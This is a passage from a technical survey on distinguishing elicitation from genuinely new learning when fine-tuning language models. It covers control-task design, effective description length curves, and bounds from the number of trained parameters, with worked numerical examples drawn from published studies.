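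Sometimes a control also can't match the real task in both inputs and outputs. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use. The same inputs give different outputs under the two functions, and one set of outputs might be more familiar than the other, so they ran the comparison twice. With the same inputs, GPT-4 scored 0.33 on the common function and 0.00 on the rare one. With the same outputs, it scored 0.44 and 0.00. Running both versions is a good way to handle this problem, because a difference that appears in both is unlikely to come from either mismatch.

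Equal final accuracy also doesn't show that a control and a real task required similar amounts of learning. A model must take in at least 640 bits or so to get 70 per cent of the reassigned people right, but it needs at most 15 bits to reach the same accuracy on the shuffled names.

The mismatch one can best afford depends on the diagnostic:

- Learning curves can tolerate a difference in starting accuracy, because one can count the examples needed to reach a fixed score. They can't tolerate different answer lengths or numbers of options, which change how much each example tells the model.
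- Parameter efficiency can tolerate different amounts of training, because each run can continue until it stops improving. The ceilings need to be close, since the measure is the number of parameters that recovers a given share of the possible gain.
- Weight distance can tolerate different final scores better than different training recipes. A longer run or a higher learning rate can move the weights further without adding any knowledge. Starting loss should match too, given how much damage contradictory facts did to unrelated knowledge in the experiments of Clemente and colleagues.

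### Shift ciphers: same task, different familiarity

The best-known attempt to vary familiarity while holding difficulty fixed uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". Undoing any of the 25 possible shifts means counting back through the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues encoded the same 100 news sentences with every shift, told the model which shift was used, and showed it one example, so the answers and instructions were practically identical across shifts. The shifts differed in how often they occur in ordinary text, which the researchers estimated from C4, a large collection of web pages.

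Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in C4. GPT-4 scored 0.82 with a shift of 1 and 0.76 with a shift of 3, but only 0.02 with a shift of 2. It scored at least 0.50 on all three common shifts and below 0.03 on the other 22. Having to count further can't explain this, because a shift of 13 was much easier than a shift of 2. Frequency in C4 is only a rough guide to GPT-4's scores. A shift of 13 is by far the most common there, but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3, possibly because its training data were different.

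The model lacks very little information, even though a score of 0.02 suggests a missing ability. Picking one shift out of 25 takes 4.6 bits, and undoing a shift of 1 twice undoes a shift of 2. Under the information definition, fine-tuning on a rare shift is therefore mostly elicitation, and the task could serve as a negative control that starts near zero. In practice, undoing the shift in two steps would often have failed, because the text is still gibberish after the first step and GPT-4 handled improbable text badly. With a shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 0.51 when the decoded sentence was probable to 0.13 when it was not.

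Because of that drop, a control with answers longer than a word should also match the real task in how probable the correct answer is. McCoy and colleagues made their sentences less probable by using another language model to replace some words with unlikely ones. Each replacement had the same length as the original, whether in letters or in tokens. They then shuffled most of the words to make the least probable set. An experimenter could use the same method to match the probability of a control's answers to that of the real task's answers.

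Newer models have made the differences harder to see. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems before answering. The model scored about equally on common and rare versions of most tasks. When it had to build words from the first or second letters of a list, it got 100 per cent right with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. Gaps in accuracy appeared when other tasks were made harder. In the shift-cipher task, for instance, a shift of 13 was again easier than a shift of 12 when the sentences were improbable. Two tasks on which a model scores close to 100 per cent may therefore still differ in difficulty, and making both harder or counting the tokens can reveal the difference.

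Later results depend heavily on the model and the prompt. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had exact-match scores of 0.36, 0.11 and 0.00 in three settings with a shift of 12, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.00 throughout. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) used automatically written instructions, which helped most with the less common shifts and improved the results of weaker reasoning models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. If a better instruction closes much of the gap, the missing information must have been short enough to fit in a prompt.

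### Other number bases, and a check for understanding

A model may also fail a rare task because it has misunderstood the instruction. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They changed a background assumption in each of 11 familiar tasks, such as the number base in arithmetic, and paired each altered task with a much simpler one that a model can do only if it has understood the change. For arithmetic, the simpler task was to give the next number after a given one, such as 20 after 18 in base 9.

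GPT-4's results on two-digit addition, in per cent, were as follows:

| Base | Direct answer | Check | Step by step | Step by step, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

In base 9 the model passed the comprehension check 90 per cent of the time but got fewer than a quarter of the sums right, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the failure. The result for Anthropic's Claude of that time is harder to interpret, because it scored 0.2 per cent on the sums and only 47.5 per cent on the check. A fine-tuning control needs a similar check, because a model that improves from 20 to 90 per cent may simply have worked out what the question meant.

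Sixteen worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's score on base-9 addition when it reasoned step by step, with no change to the weights. Most of the required ability was evidently already in the model, so the task would make a poor positive control despite the low initial score.

A changed rule does not contradict the model's prior on every question. If no column carries, a sum has the same digits in base 9 and base 10. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both. This happens in about 24 per cent of random two-digit sums in base 9. Wu and colleagues must have left most of these sums out, because a model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would otherwise have scored about 24 per cent, far above Claude's 0.2 per cent. Anyone who builds a prior-contradicting task by changing a rule should count the questions on which the old rule still gives the right answer.

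Two bases may differ in difficulty, and Wu and colleagues admit that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn, while sums in base 9 tend to be longer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares base 7 with base 10 and notes that the same number of digits covers different ranges. Three digits reach 342 in base 7 and 999 in base 10.

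Number bases may also differ in how models learn to represent them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models to add six-digit numbers in base 10, 15 or 16. Simple classifiers could perfectly read the remainder after dividing by 2, 5 or 10 from the internal states of the base-10 model, and the remainder after dividing by 3, 5 or 15 from those of the base-15 model. In the base-16 model they did no better than guessing. The paper attributes this to 10 and 15 being products of different primes, which 16 is not. If that is right, base 14 or 15 would have been a closer match to base 10 than bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, each of which is a prime or a power of one. However, the experiment did not measure how many examples a model needs to learn each base.

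The scores in the table are now out of date. In a small test in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem, whatever the base. Changed assumptions can still lower scores in other settings. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with contrary-to-fact rules. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent. A control chosen for its low score in one of these studies therefore needs retesting on the model being studied.

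### One set of inputs with true and false labels

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, matched inputs by giving each question two labels, one true and one systematically false. They built their 12 sets of binary questions for a different purpose, to test whether the truth can be recovered from a model's internal states when its answers are false. Each question also has a difficulty score. In the addition set, the false rule accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. When the question is whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the false label depends on whether the city's longitude is above zero.

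These pairs share their inputs, answer words and number of options, but they may differ in other ways. The two rules agree on many questions, such as whether Berlin is northern, so only some of the false labels contradict the model. Mallen and colleagues report the balance and the overlap for each set, so an experimenter can select questions that equalise them.

The difficulty scores also need care. For cities, the score is based on population, and larger cities count as easier. When the question is whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, the answer is always yes in the easiest quarter of the set, so difficulty can't be separated from label balance there. For three of the language sets, the score is the average loss of the pretrained Pythia models after five examples, which measures difficulty for a learner with a prior, and only for the true labels. Most of the 12 scores modestly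 predicted a model's performance, but city population did not.

Some of the false labels were hard to learn. To measure this, Mallen and colleagues trained one classifier on a model's states with the false labels and another with the true labels. They then compared how well each ranked true statements above false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the hardest quarter of the squaring questions, the classifier trained on false labels scored 0.26 and the one trained on true labels scored 0.82, so the two behaved very differently. The corresponding scores were 0.89 and 0.93 for state and provincial capitals, and 0.64 and 0.64 for book authors. The false labels for capitals depend on whether the city is the largest in its region. Capitals often are, so overlap between the two sets of labels may explain part of the similarity in those scores.

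Each false rule fits in a sentence and uses facts the model may well know, such as longitudes. The quirky datasets are therefore closer to the shuffled names than to the reassigned people. They are suitable as negative controls that contradict the prior, but a positive control would still require random labels for the same questions.

### The choice of answer code

The words used as labels can change what a model learns from the same examples. In an informal experiment, someone fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 256 tweets labelled as positive or negative. The prompt only told the model to evaluate the text. Four versions used different labels for positive and negative, in that order: "Positive"/"Negative", "1"/"0", "0"/"1" and "Horizontal"/"Vertical". Every label was a single token, and each version had three training runs.

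All four versions learned the task and could also do it in French. When the experimenter then asked for the opposite of the model's evaluation, only the versions with "Positive" and "Negative" or with "1" for positive ever managed it. The experiment is small, and it tested how well the training generalised rather than how fast the model learned. But the tweets and the judgement were the same in every version, so training on a control with odd labels may generalise differently from training on a real task with sensible ones, for reasons other than novelty.

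*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found a similar effect when the questions were written differently. Models' accuracy varied when the same sums used digits from other scripts. A list showing which digit corresponded to which helped most, though it contained nothing about how to do the arithmetic.

If the prompt doesn't list the permitted answers, the model must also learn the code words themselves. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so learning which eight nonsense words stand for which occupations takes about 133 bits, rather than the 15.3 assumed in the four-way design.

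### Building the four occupation tasks

The controls use the same format as the real task. For chemistry questions with four lettered options, the controls would use four occupations and the same letters, and each arbitrary answer would contain two bits of information instead of three. The steps below still use eight occupations and 500 people.

1. Ask the model for the occupations of a large pool of real people, many times and in several wordings. Keep those it reliably gets right, and choose 62 or 63 for each occupation. Set aside another ten per occupation for testing.
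2. Invent 500 names that match the real ones in token length and apparent nationality. Check that the model has no clear expectation about their occupations.
3. Choose occupation names and nonsense words with the same number of tokens.
4. Write a dozen sentence patterns that give no hint of an occupation, and reserve four of them for testing. List the eight permitted answers in every prompt, in random order.
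5. For the shuffled names, draw a shuffle that leaves no name in its old place. For the nonsense names, pair words and occupations at random.
6. For the two arbitrary tasks, deal out a fixed pack of 500 labels so that the balance stays the same. This lowers the novelty for the invented people only slightly, from 1,500 bits to about 1,471. For the reassigned people, swap labels between pairs until nobody has their true occupation, then make many thousands of further random swaps that preserve this. About 1,375 bits remain.
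7. Record accuracy and loss before training, and check that the model understands the prompt.
8. Train a small network from random weights on all four tasks. If the number of examples it needs differs much, look for clues in the names or a mismatch in the tokens, and rebuild the tasks.
9. Train the pretrained model on each task for long enough to find its ceiling.

With the model from the earlier example, which gives each true occupation a probability of 99 per cent, the four tasks should come out roughly like this:

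| | Shuffled names | Reassigned people | Nonsense names | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, prompt, number of options | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| People | Real | Same real people | Same real people | Invented, similar names |
| Answer words | Occupations | Occupations | Nonsense, same token length | Occupations |
| People per label | 62 or 63 | 62 or 63 | 62 or 63 | 62 or 63 |
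| Starting accuracy | Near 0% | Near 0% | About 12.5% | About 12.5% |
| Starting loss per label | 9.5 bits | 9.5 bits | About 3 bits | About 3 bits |
| Ceiling, people seen in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ceiling, unseen people | Near 100% | Chance | Near 100% | Chance |
| Examples needed from random weights | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Novelty | 13.9 bits | About 1,375 bits | 15.3 bits | About 1,471 bits |

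## What should a learning curve look like when the learning is known to be new?

The learning curves for the four occupation tasks should differ predictably. Knowing one invented person's occupation doesn't help a model predict the next person's, so it can only improve one person at a time. When the occupation names are shuffled, about two dozen examples should be enough to show what nearly every occupation is now called, after which the model can answer for everybody. Whether a researcher sees this difference depends on how she summarises the curve and how many examples her smallest training run contains.

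### From a training log to a number of bits

EDL relies on the fact that a model that predicts well can also compress. If two people have the same model, one can send the other a label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gives the label. That is one bit if p is a half and three bits if p is an eighth. Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same training questions, but only Alice has the labels. The calculation then goes as follows:

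1. Alice sends Bob the first label, at the cost set by the untrained model's prediction.
2. Both train their copies on that example in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
3. They do the same for each of the n examples, always using the latest model to encode the next label, and Alice adds up the costs.
4. They can then train for further passes through the data at no cost, because Bob has all the labels.
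5. They measure the final model's average loss on new examples from the same source, multiply it by n and subtract the result from Alice's total.

In symbols,

EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n · L_test

where pᵢ₋₁ is the prediction of the model after i − 1 examples and L_test is the final loss. The subtraction removes whatever the final model still can't predict. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the loss of the best possible model instead, which is usually unknown. EDL needs only a training log and a test set.

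Per-example EDL is total EDL divided by n, which equals the average loss during the first pass minus the final loss. Donoway and colleagues expect it to fall steadily under elicitation as the training set grows. Under new learning, they expect it to rise at first, while each new example still adds a lot to what the model can do, and then fall once the examples become redundant. They also expect total EDL, relative to the model's improvement, to be small under elicitation and large under new learning.

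### The curve for 500 invented people

An ideal learner would give all eight occupations equal probability for anyone it has not seen, and would never forget a label. Each training sentence mentions one of the 500 invented people at random, so the learner's loss would be three bits the first time a person appears and zero after that. Donoway and colleagues analyse this kind of task as a coupon-collector problem, named after the puzzle of how many packets one must buy to complete a set of picture cards.

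After 100 sentences the learner has met about 91 different people and paid 272 bits. A new sentence would still mention someone it hasn't met 82 per cent of the time, so its final loss is 2.46 bits. Subtracting 246 from 272 leaves an EDL of about 27 bits, or 0.27 per example. Larger training sets give these results:

| Training sentences | First-pass cost (bits) | Final loss (bits) | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example | EDL per example, shuffled names |
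|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 272 | 2.46 | 27 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 949 | 1.10 | 397 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1,297 | 0.41 | 892 | 0.89 | 0.015 |
| 2,000 | 1,473 | 0.05 | 1,363 | 0.68 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.0001 | 1,499 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

Per-example EDL rises and then falls, as predicted for new learning. Donoway and colleagues' formula puts the peak at about 1.79 times the number of separate things the model has to learn, or about 900 sentences here. At that point, one person in six has not yet appeared. The paper's main text links the fast growth of EDL to the point where the model has seen every person, but that takes more than 3,000 sentences, and by the formula total EDL grows fastest at 500.

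The last column is for an ideal learner that already knows which real people share an occupation and has to learn only the eight shuffled names. Its per-example EDL also rises and then falls, peaking at about 8 examples if the learner works out the last name by elimination and at 12 to 14 if every name takes three bits to learn. A researcher whose smallest training set had 100 sentences would see only the decline.

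The choice of training set sizes can therefore change the conclusion. Per-example EDL would fall from 0.89 to 0.30 across runs of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 sentences about invented people, a pattern that is supposed to indicate elicitation, but it would rise across runs of 100, 500 and 1,000 sentences on the same task. With a real task, nobody knows in advance how many separate things the model has to learn, so the researcher can't tell whether her runs come before or after the peak. It is safer to start with a single example and keep doubling the training set until total EDL stops growing.

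The total separates the two tasks much better than the shape does, if the runs are long enough. It levels off at about 1,500 bits for the invented people and 15.3 bits for the shuffled names. After only 100 examples, the totals are 27 and 15 bits, which a noisy experiment could easily confuse.

Small totals are also hard to measure in long runs, because the calculation multiplies any error in the final loss by n, the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, an error of 0.02 bits in the loss changes EDL by 20 bits, which is more than all the new information in the shuffled names. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the variation across datasets or random orderings along with the estimate.

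These figures assume that every person appears equally often. If 50 of the 500 invented people account for 90 per cent of the sentences, the same learner's per-example EDL is about 0.8 at 100 sentences, 0.3 at 500 and 0.2 at 1,000. The curve now falls throughout the measured range, although the task still contains 1,500 bits. Total EDL is only 562 bits after 5,000 sentences because the learner has not yet seen many of the rarer people. Donoway and colleagues make the same point with a general model, in which a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the expected loss by only πΔ. Names, words and facts occur very unevenly in ordinary text, so a real task that requires new learning may well produce a falling curve.

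### What a contradicted prior adds

Suppose the model gives a real person's true occupation a probability of 0.93 and each of the other seven occupations 0.01. If the task labels Marie Curie a lawyer, the model's loss on the first label is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. For an invented person the loss would be 3 bits, even though that label would be just as novel.

A good model would eventually learn that the true occupations are always wrong and divide its probability equally among the other seven, which lowers its loss to 2.8 bits. Suppose this happens after 20 examples. Per-example EDL is then 3.8 at 20 examples, 1.00 at 100, 0.89 at 500, 0.91 at 1,000 and 0.68 at 2,000. The rise that should indicate new learning almost disappears, even though the model has to memorize a randomly assigned occupation for each of 500 people.

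The high early loss comes from the model having to learn that the usual occupations are wrong for everyone. Learning this improves predictions for people the model has not yet seen, so EDL should count it. But the model learns it quickly, which gives the curve the steep start of elicitation. The experimenter can remove most of this loss from the training run by explaining in the prompt that all the occupations have changed, much as Bornschein and colleagues did with their flipped labels. Comparing runs with and without the explanation would show how much of the curve's shape came from the prior.

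A random-label control, where every sentence gets a fresh random occupation, is affected too. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL should average zero on such a task, but they assume that the model starts close to uniform predictions. A model that starts with a probability of 0.93 on the true occupation has an average loss of 5.8 bits on random labels, which it can reduce to 3 bits by learning that the labels are random. If that also takes 20 examples, the EDL is about 57 bits, nearly four times the novelty of the shuffled names. It would be better to use invented people for a random-label control that should have an EDL of zero.

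Overfitting pushes the result in the other direction. A model that memorises random labels may become confident about new sentences and get most of them wrong, raising its final loss above 3 bits. With 1,000 training sentences and a final loss of 5 bits, EDL would be about minus 2,000. This is consistent with Donoway and colleagues' proof that EDL can't be negative on average, because the proof covers only training that doesn't increase the expected loss. Stopping the run when the held-out loss stops falling largely avoids the problem.

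Learning the answer format has an effect similar to learning that the prior is wrong. A model that has to reply with an unfamiliar phrase has high loss on that phrase at first and then almost none. Donoway and colleagues write in their main text that per-example EDL may fall during format learning and rise later as the ability develops, but in their appendix they derive a rise that starts at the first example. These accounts can both be true if this early rise ends within a few examples, too soon for most experiments to record. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

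### Slow training can look like new learning

Unlike an ideal learner, gradient descent does not take everything it can from each example. How far it falls short depends on the optimiser and the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights. For example, the task with nonsense names has a novelty of 15.3 bits, but if the learning rate is very low, the loss might fall in a straight line from 3 bits to zero over 1,000 examples. The average loss during the pass is then 1.5 bits, so total EDL is 1,500 bits, the same as for an ideal learner on the invented people. Per-example EDL also rises all the way to the thousandth example, so both signatures would wrongly indicate new learning.

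Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training algorithm and call this a feature, since some procedures extract information more efficiently than others. That is reasonable for measuring a training procedure, but the dependence is a source of error when the goal is to find out what a model knew beforehand. They recommend keeping the algorithm fixed across comparisons or varying it deliberately, but a fixed setting can still suit one method or task better than another. For example, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends a learning rate of 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, a 33-fold difference. Using either rate for both methods would compare a well-tuned run with a badly tuned one. It is fairer to search the same range of rates on every task and compare the best results.

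However, EDL cannot fall much below the novelty of an arbitrary assignment that the model has fully learned, whichever optimiser is used. Alice's message, together with the original model, the questions and the training code, is enough to rebuild the final model, so the counting argument for short programs also applies to the message. If the final model gets every reassigned person right with almost no loss left, Alice must have sent about 1,375 bits or more, except with negligible probability.

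So a small total EDL with a final loss near zero is strong evidence of elicitation, but a large total EDL is weaker evidence of new learning. Total EDL passes the positive controls almost automatically if the training runs are long enough, so the negative controls (shuffled names and nonsense names) are the proper test of it. The shape of the per-example curve can fail on either kind of control.

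### Teaching the skill first

The main empirical test is in *Bits That Count*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its tasks cover arithmetic, multi-step reasoning, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In a preview of the experiments, Donoway and colleagues list Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. They report that, across these models, per-example EDL fell steadily under elicitation and rose at first under new learning. In many of the cases that *Bits That Count* classes as elicitation, a few bits in a single example were enough to produce a large part of the model's maximum performance.

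Randomly permuting the labels reduced EDL to near zero. This shows that EDL doesn't simply measure training effort, but it doesn't test whether EDL can distinguish elicitation from new learning.

Donoway and colleagues did test this in one experiment, by teaching a model multiplication before the target task. This cut the information needed 10- to 100-fold and changed the shape of the target task's learning curve from the pattern for new learning to the pattern for elicitation. They also express the information needed in bits per trainable parameter.

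This is the strongest published control because the researchers decide whether the model has the skill. Both arms can use the same questions, answers, test set and training settings, so there is no need to argue that two different tasks are equally difficult. The experiment also shows that the reading responds to a change in the model's knowledge. Comparing a task that seems familiar with one that seems new can't show this, because the tasks will also differ in other ways.

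A model that has practised multiplication has also practised reading numbers and replying with digits, and either could speed up learning on the next task. To check for this, a researcher can give a second copy of the model a sham lesson that is equally long and looks similar but omits the necessary skill. If the sham lesson produced most of the reduction in EDL, the reduction would reflect the practice rather than the skill.

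The invented people would suit such an experiment well. The experimenter randomly divides 500 of them into eight groups, each named with a nonsense word, and teaches the model each person's group, which takes 1,500 bits. She then gives each group an occupation and fine-tunes the model on the occupations. A model that has retained the groups needs only 15.3 more bits, instead of about 1,500. For the sham lesson, she teaches a second copy the groups of 500 different invented people. Total EDL on the occupations should be near 15 bits after the real lesson and near 1,500 after the sham. If both were near 1,500, the model might not have learned the groups, or might be unable to use them when a question takes a new form, so she would need to check for that separately.

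*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from random weights on 808,000 multiplication examples, of which a chosen fraction included the working. When that fraction was 10 or 25 per cent, the accuracy of the models' most likely answers rose from almost zero before reinforcement learning to 100 per cent during it. The training data had already contained the full method, and reinforcement learning made the models use it, although the scores alone would suggest a new ability. The study did not measure EDL, but its models would make good test cases for it.

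Controlling the pretraining data is another way to make sure that a model lacks an ability. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a model trained on a restricted range of school knowledge. It scored 34.0 per cent on mathematics problems up to the fifth grade of American primary school and 6.0 per cent on more advanced ones. When worked examples in ordinary prose were added to the prompt, the scores were 36.8 and 5.9 per cent. The examples affected the model's behaviour, since they changed the length of its replies, but they did not bring out any hidden ability on the advanced problems. Teaching this model the later material could provide a positive control that is much closer to a real task than random occupations are. However, the material's novelty in bits would be unknown, and the model might be able to solve some of the advanced problems from what it had learned about the simpler ones.

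### Hidden abilities and unknown facts

Experiments on speed of learning predate EDL. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count particular letters in artificial strings. They then fine-tuned the models to count a different letter, which sometimes made the first ability seem to disappear. Finally, they retrained the models on the original task and measured how quickly the ability returned. It returned within 100 to 1,000 training steps when pretraining had included enough examples of the second letter, and in about 3,000 when that letter had been rare. A comparison model that had learned to count only the second letter needed 4,500 steps, and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates.

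The ability that came back most slowly thus took two-thirds as long as one the comparison model had never had, so a researcher who relied on the number of steps could easily mistake it for new learning. The comparison model also knew how to count one letter, so it may not have needed much new information to count another. And if Jain and colleagues had used only the lower learning rate, the comparison model's poor result would have reflected that rate more than the task.

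They repeated the experiment with models trained on TinyStories. Some models had learned to write stories with a plot twist and then received training to stop. A control model had never seen twists labelled as such in pretraining, or more exactly had trained on data without them. One of the suppressed models and the control both started with twists in 12 per cent of their stories, which makes them a good pair to compare:

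| Training steps | Ability suppressed | Ability absent from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The suppressed model had more twists after 30 steps than the control had after 300, although both started with the same score. By 3,000 steps the control had overtaken it, so a comparison of final scores would have missed the difference. However, nearly all the figures that Jain and colleagues report for this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. If so, the gap at 30 steps would be only nine stories against five.

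Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied new learning in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions about real people, places and organisations. To find out which answers the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts, and took the most likely answer and 16 random samples from each. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36 per cent of the facts.

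When the model already knew half of the training facts, it fitted the unknown half much more slowly. It reached its best score on held-out questions after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had fitted most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had fitted them all. One would expect this difference between elicitation and new learning, and it appears here with real facts in a fairly large model.

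For some of the unknown facts, though, the model had no settled answer, and for others it may have assigned high probability to a wrong one. Part of the slow learning could therefore come from the prior, as it did for the contradictory facts that Clemente and colleagues tested. Gekhman and colleagues considered using made-up facts, which would have removed this uncertainty, but decided against it because such facts might behave differently from real ones. The same worry applies to the invented people and is a good reason to include the reassigned people as well.

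The study's choice of test questions also matters for computing EDL on such data. The test facts were different from the training facts, which suited a study of whether fine-tuning damages existing knowledge. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5 per cent on the test at its best point and 25.8 per cent after 50 passes, while a model trained only on the best-known facts scored 40.5 and 40.0 per cent. If the final loss comes from a test like this, learning more of the new facts can lower EDL, and stopping when the test score peaks ends the run before the model has learned most of them.

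The effect would be extreme for the invented people. After 5,000 sentences, the ideal learner has a total loss of 1,500 bits and can predict the occupation of everyone in its training set, but its loss on other people is still 3 bits per sentence. Testing it on those other people would give an EDL of 1,500 − 15,000 = −13,500 bits. The EDL would be 1,499 bits if the test instead used new sentences about people in the training set.

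## Can the number of trained parameters tell new learning from elicitation?

A model that improves after training very few parameters cannot have learned much that was new, but needing many parameters proves little. EDL estimates how many bits a model learned from its training data, while the number of trained parameters limits how many it could have stored. If training changes only 13 parameters of 16 bits each, the trained model differs from the original by at most 208 bits, whatever the data contained. Trying seven learning rates and keeping the best raises this limit by 2.8 bits, and random choices made before training don't raise it. Specifying the occupations of 500 invented people takes about 1,500 bits, so a model that got them all right after such training must have known most of them already.

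This reasoning predates elicitation diagnostics. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of independent directions in which training must be able to move the weights to reach a set share of the performance that training all the weights would give. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the idea to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They found that fine-tuning a pretrained model needs only a small number of dimensions, and LoRA built on that finding.

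### From random parameters to thirteen

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses the same approach to study elicitation. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. These counts are upper limits, because fewer parameters might be enough if they were chosen better. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. It also held when the models used more computation to answer.

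A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then faster, then levels off, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. In a hypothetical case, if the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the count and passes through 50 per cent at 100 parameters and 95 per cent at 10,000, it gives about 19 per cent at 10 parameters and 81 per cent at 1,000. Because the rise is gradual, no single count marks where the model has "enough" parameters.

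The paper treats the abilities it studies as latent, so its counts still need comparing with counts from tasks known to be new.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that can train far fewer parameters than ordinary LoRA, whose smallest adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest directions of each weight matrix fixed. A short list of trainable numbers, combined with fixed random matrices, determines how the update mixes those directions. Many weight matrices can share the same list, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

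Reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers and is rewarded for correct ones, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent with 13 trained parameters, and to 95 per cent with 120. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 208 bits. Not counting the fixed code, this is an upper limit on the novelty of reaching 91 per cent for this model.

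The size of the gain is less certain. In another table, the same model starts at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters on harder problems raises it to 91.8. That baseline comes from a different paper, so prompting or scoring may account for the twelve-point difference between the two baselines. If so, much of the headline gain could come from presenting answers in the form the scorer expects. The average over six mathematics tests is more convincing evidence. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 parameters and to 55.2 with full fine-tuning, so the 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

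Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and only its style has to change, for example by writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics. They also found that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems, and that larger models need fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. A cut-off found on one model may be wrong for another, so the controls have to use the same model as the real task.

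The training method matters even more. When Morris and colleagues trained on written solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, the GSM8K score was only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Training on solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the many details of wording in a written solution, which the model has to fit even though they don't help solve the problem. Elicitation can therefore require many parameters when the answers are long. The occupation tasks largely avoid this because each answer is a single word.

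Reinforcement learning may rarely reward the model on the reassigned people. If the model gives each true occupation a probability of 99 per cent, it gives the assigned one a probability of about 1 in 700, so eight sampled answers include it about 1 per cent of the time. For an invented person, eight samples include the right answer 66 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore fail on the reassigned people because the model never received a reward, however many parameters were trained, so the invented people are the better positive control for this method.

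### How many bits a parameter holds

A 16-bit parameter usually stores far less than 16 bits about a task. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on controlled sets of facts and estimated that the models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. That figure is for whole models and may not hold for an adapter, which has to act through a frozen network.

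Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters directly. They trained them to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048, so every sequence contains exactly 704 bits. Any saving below 704 bits must be information about that sequence that the adapter stored. They enlarged the training set until the total stored stopped growing, and divided this total by the number of trainable parameters. On a base model with 2.2 million parameters, they found:

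| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
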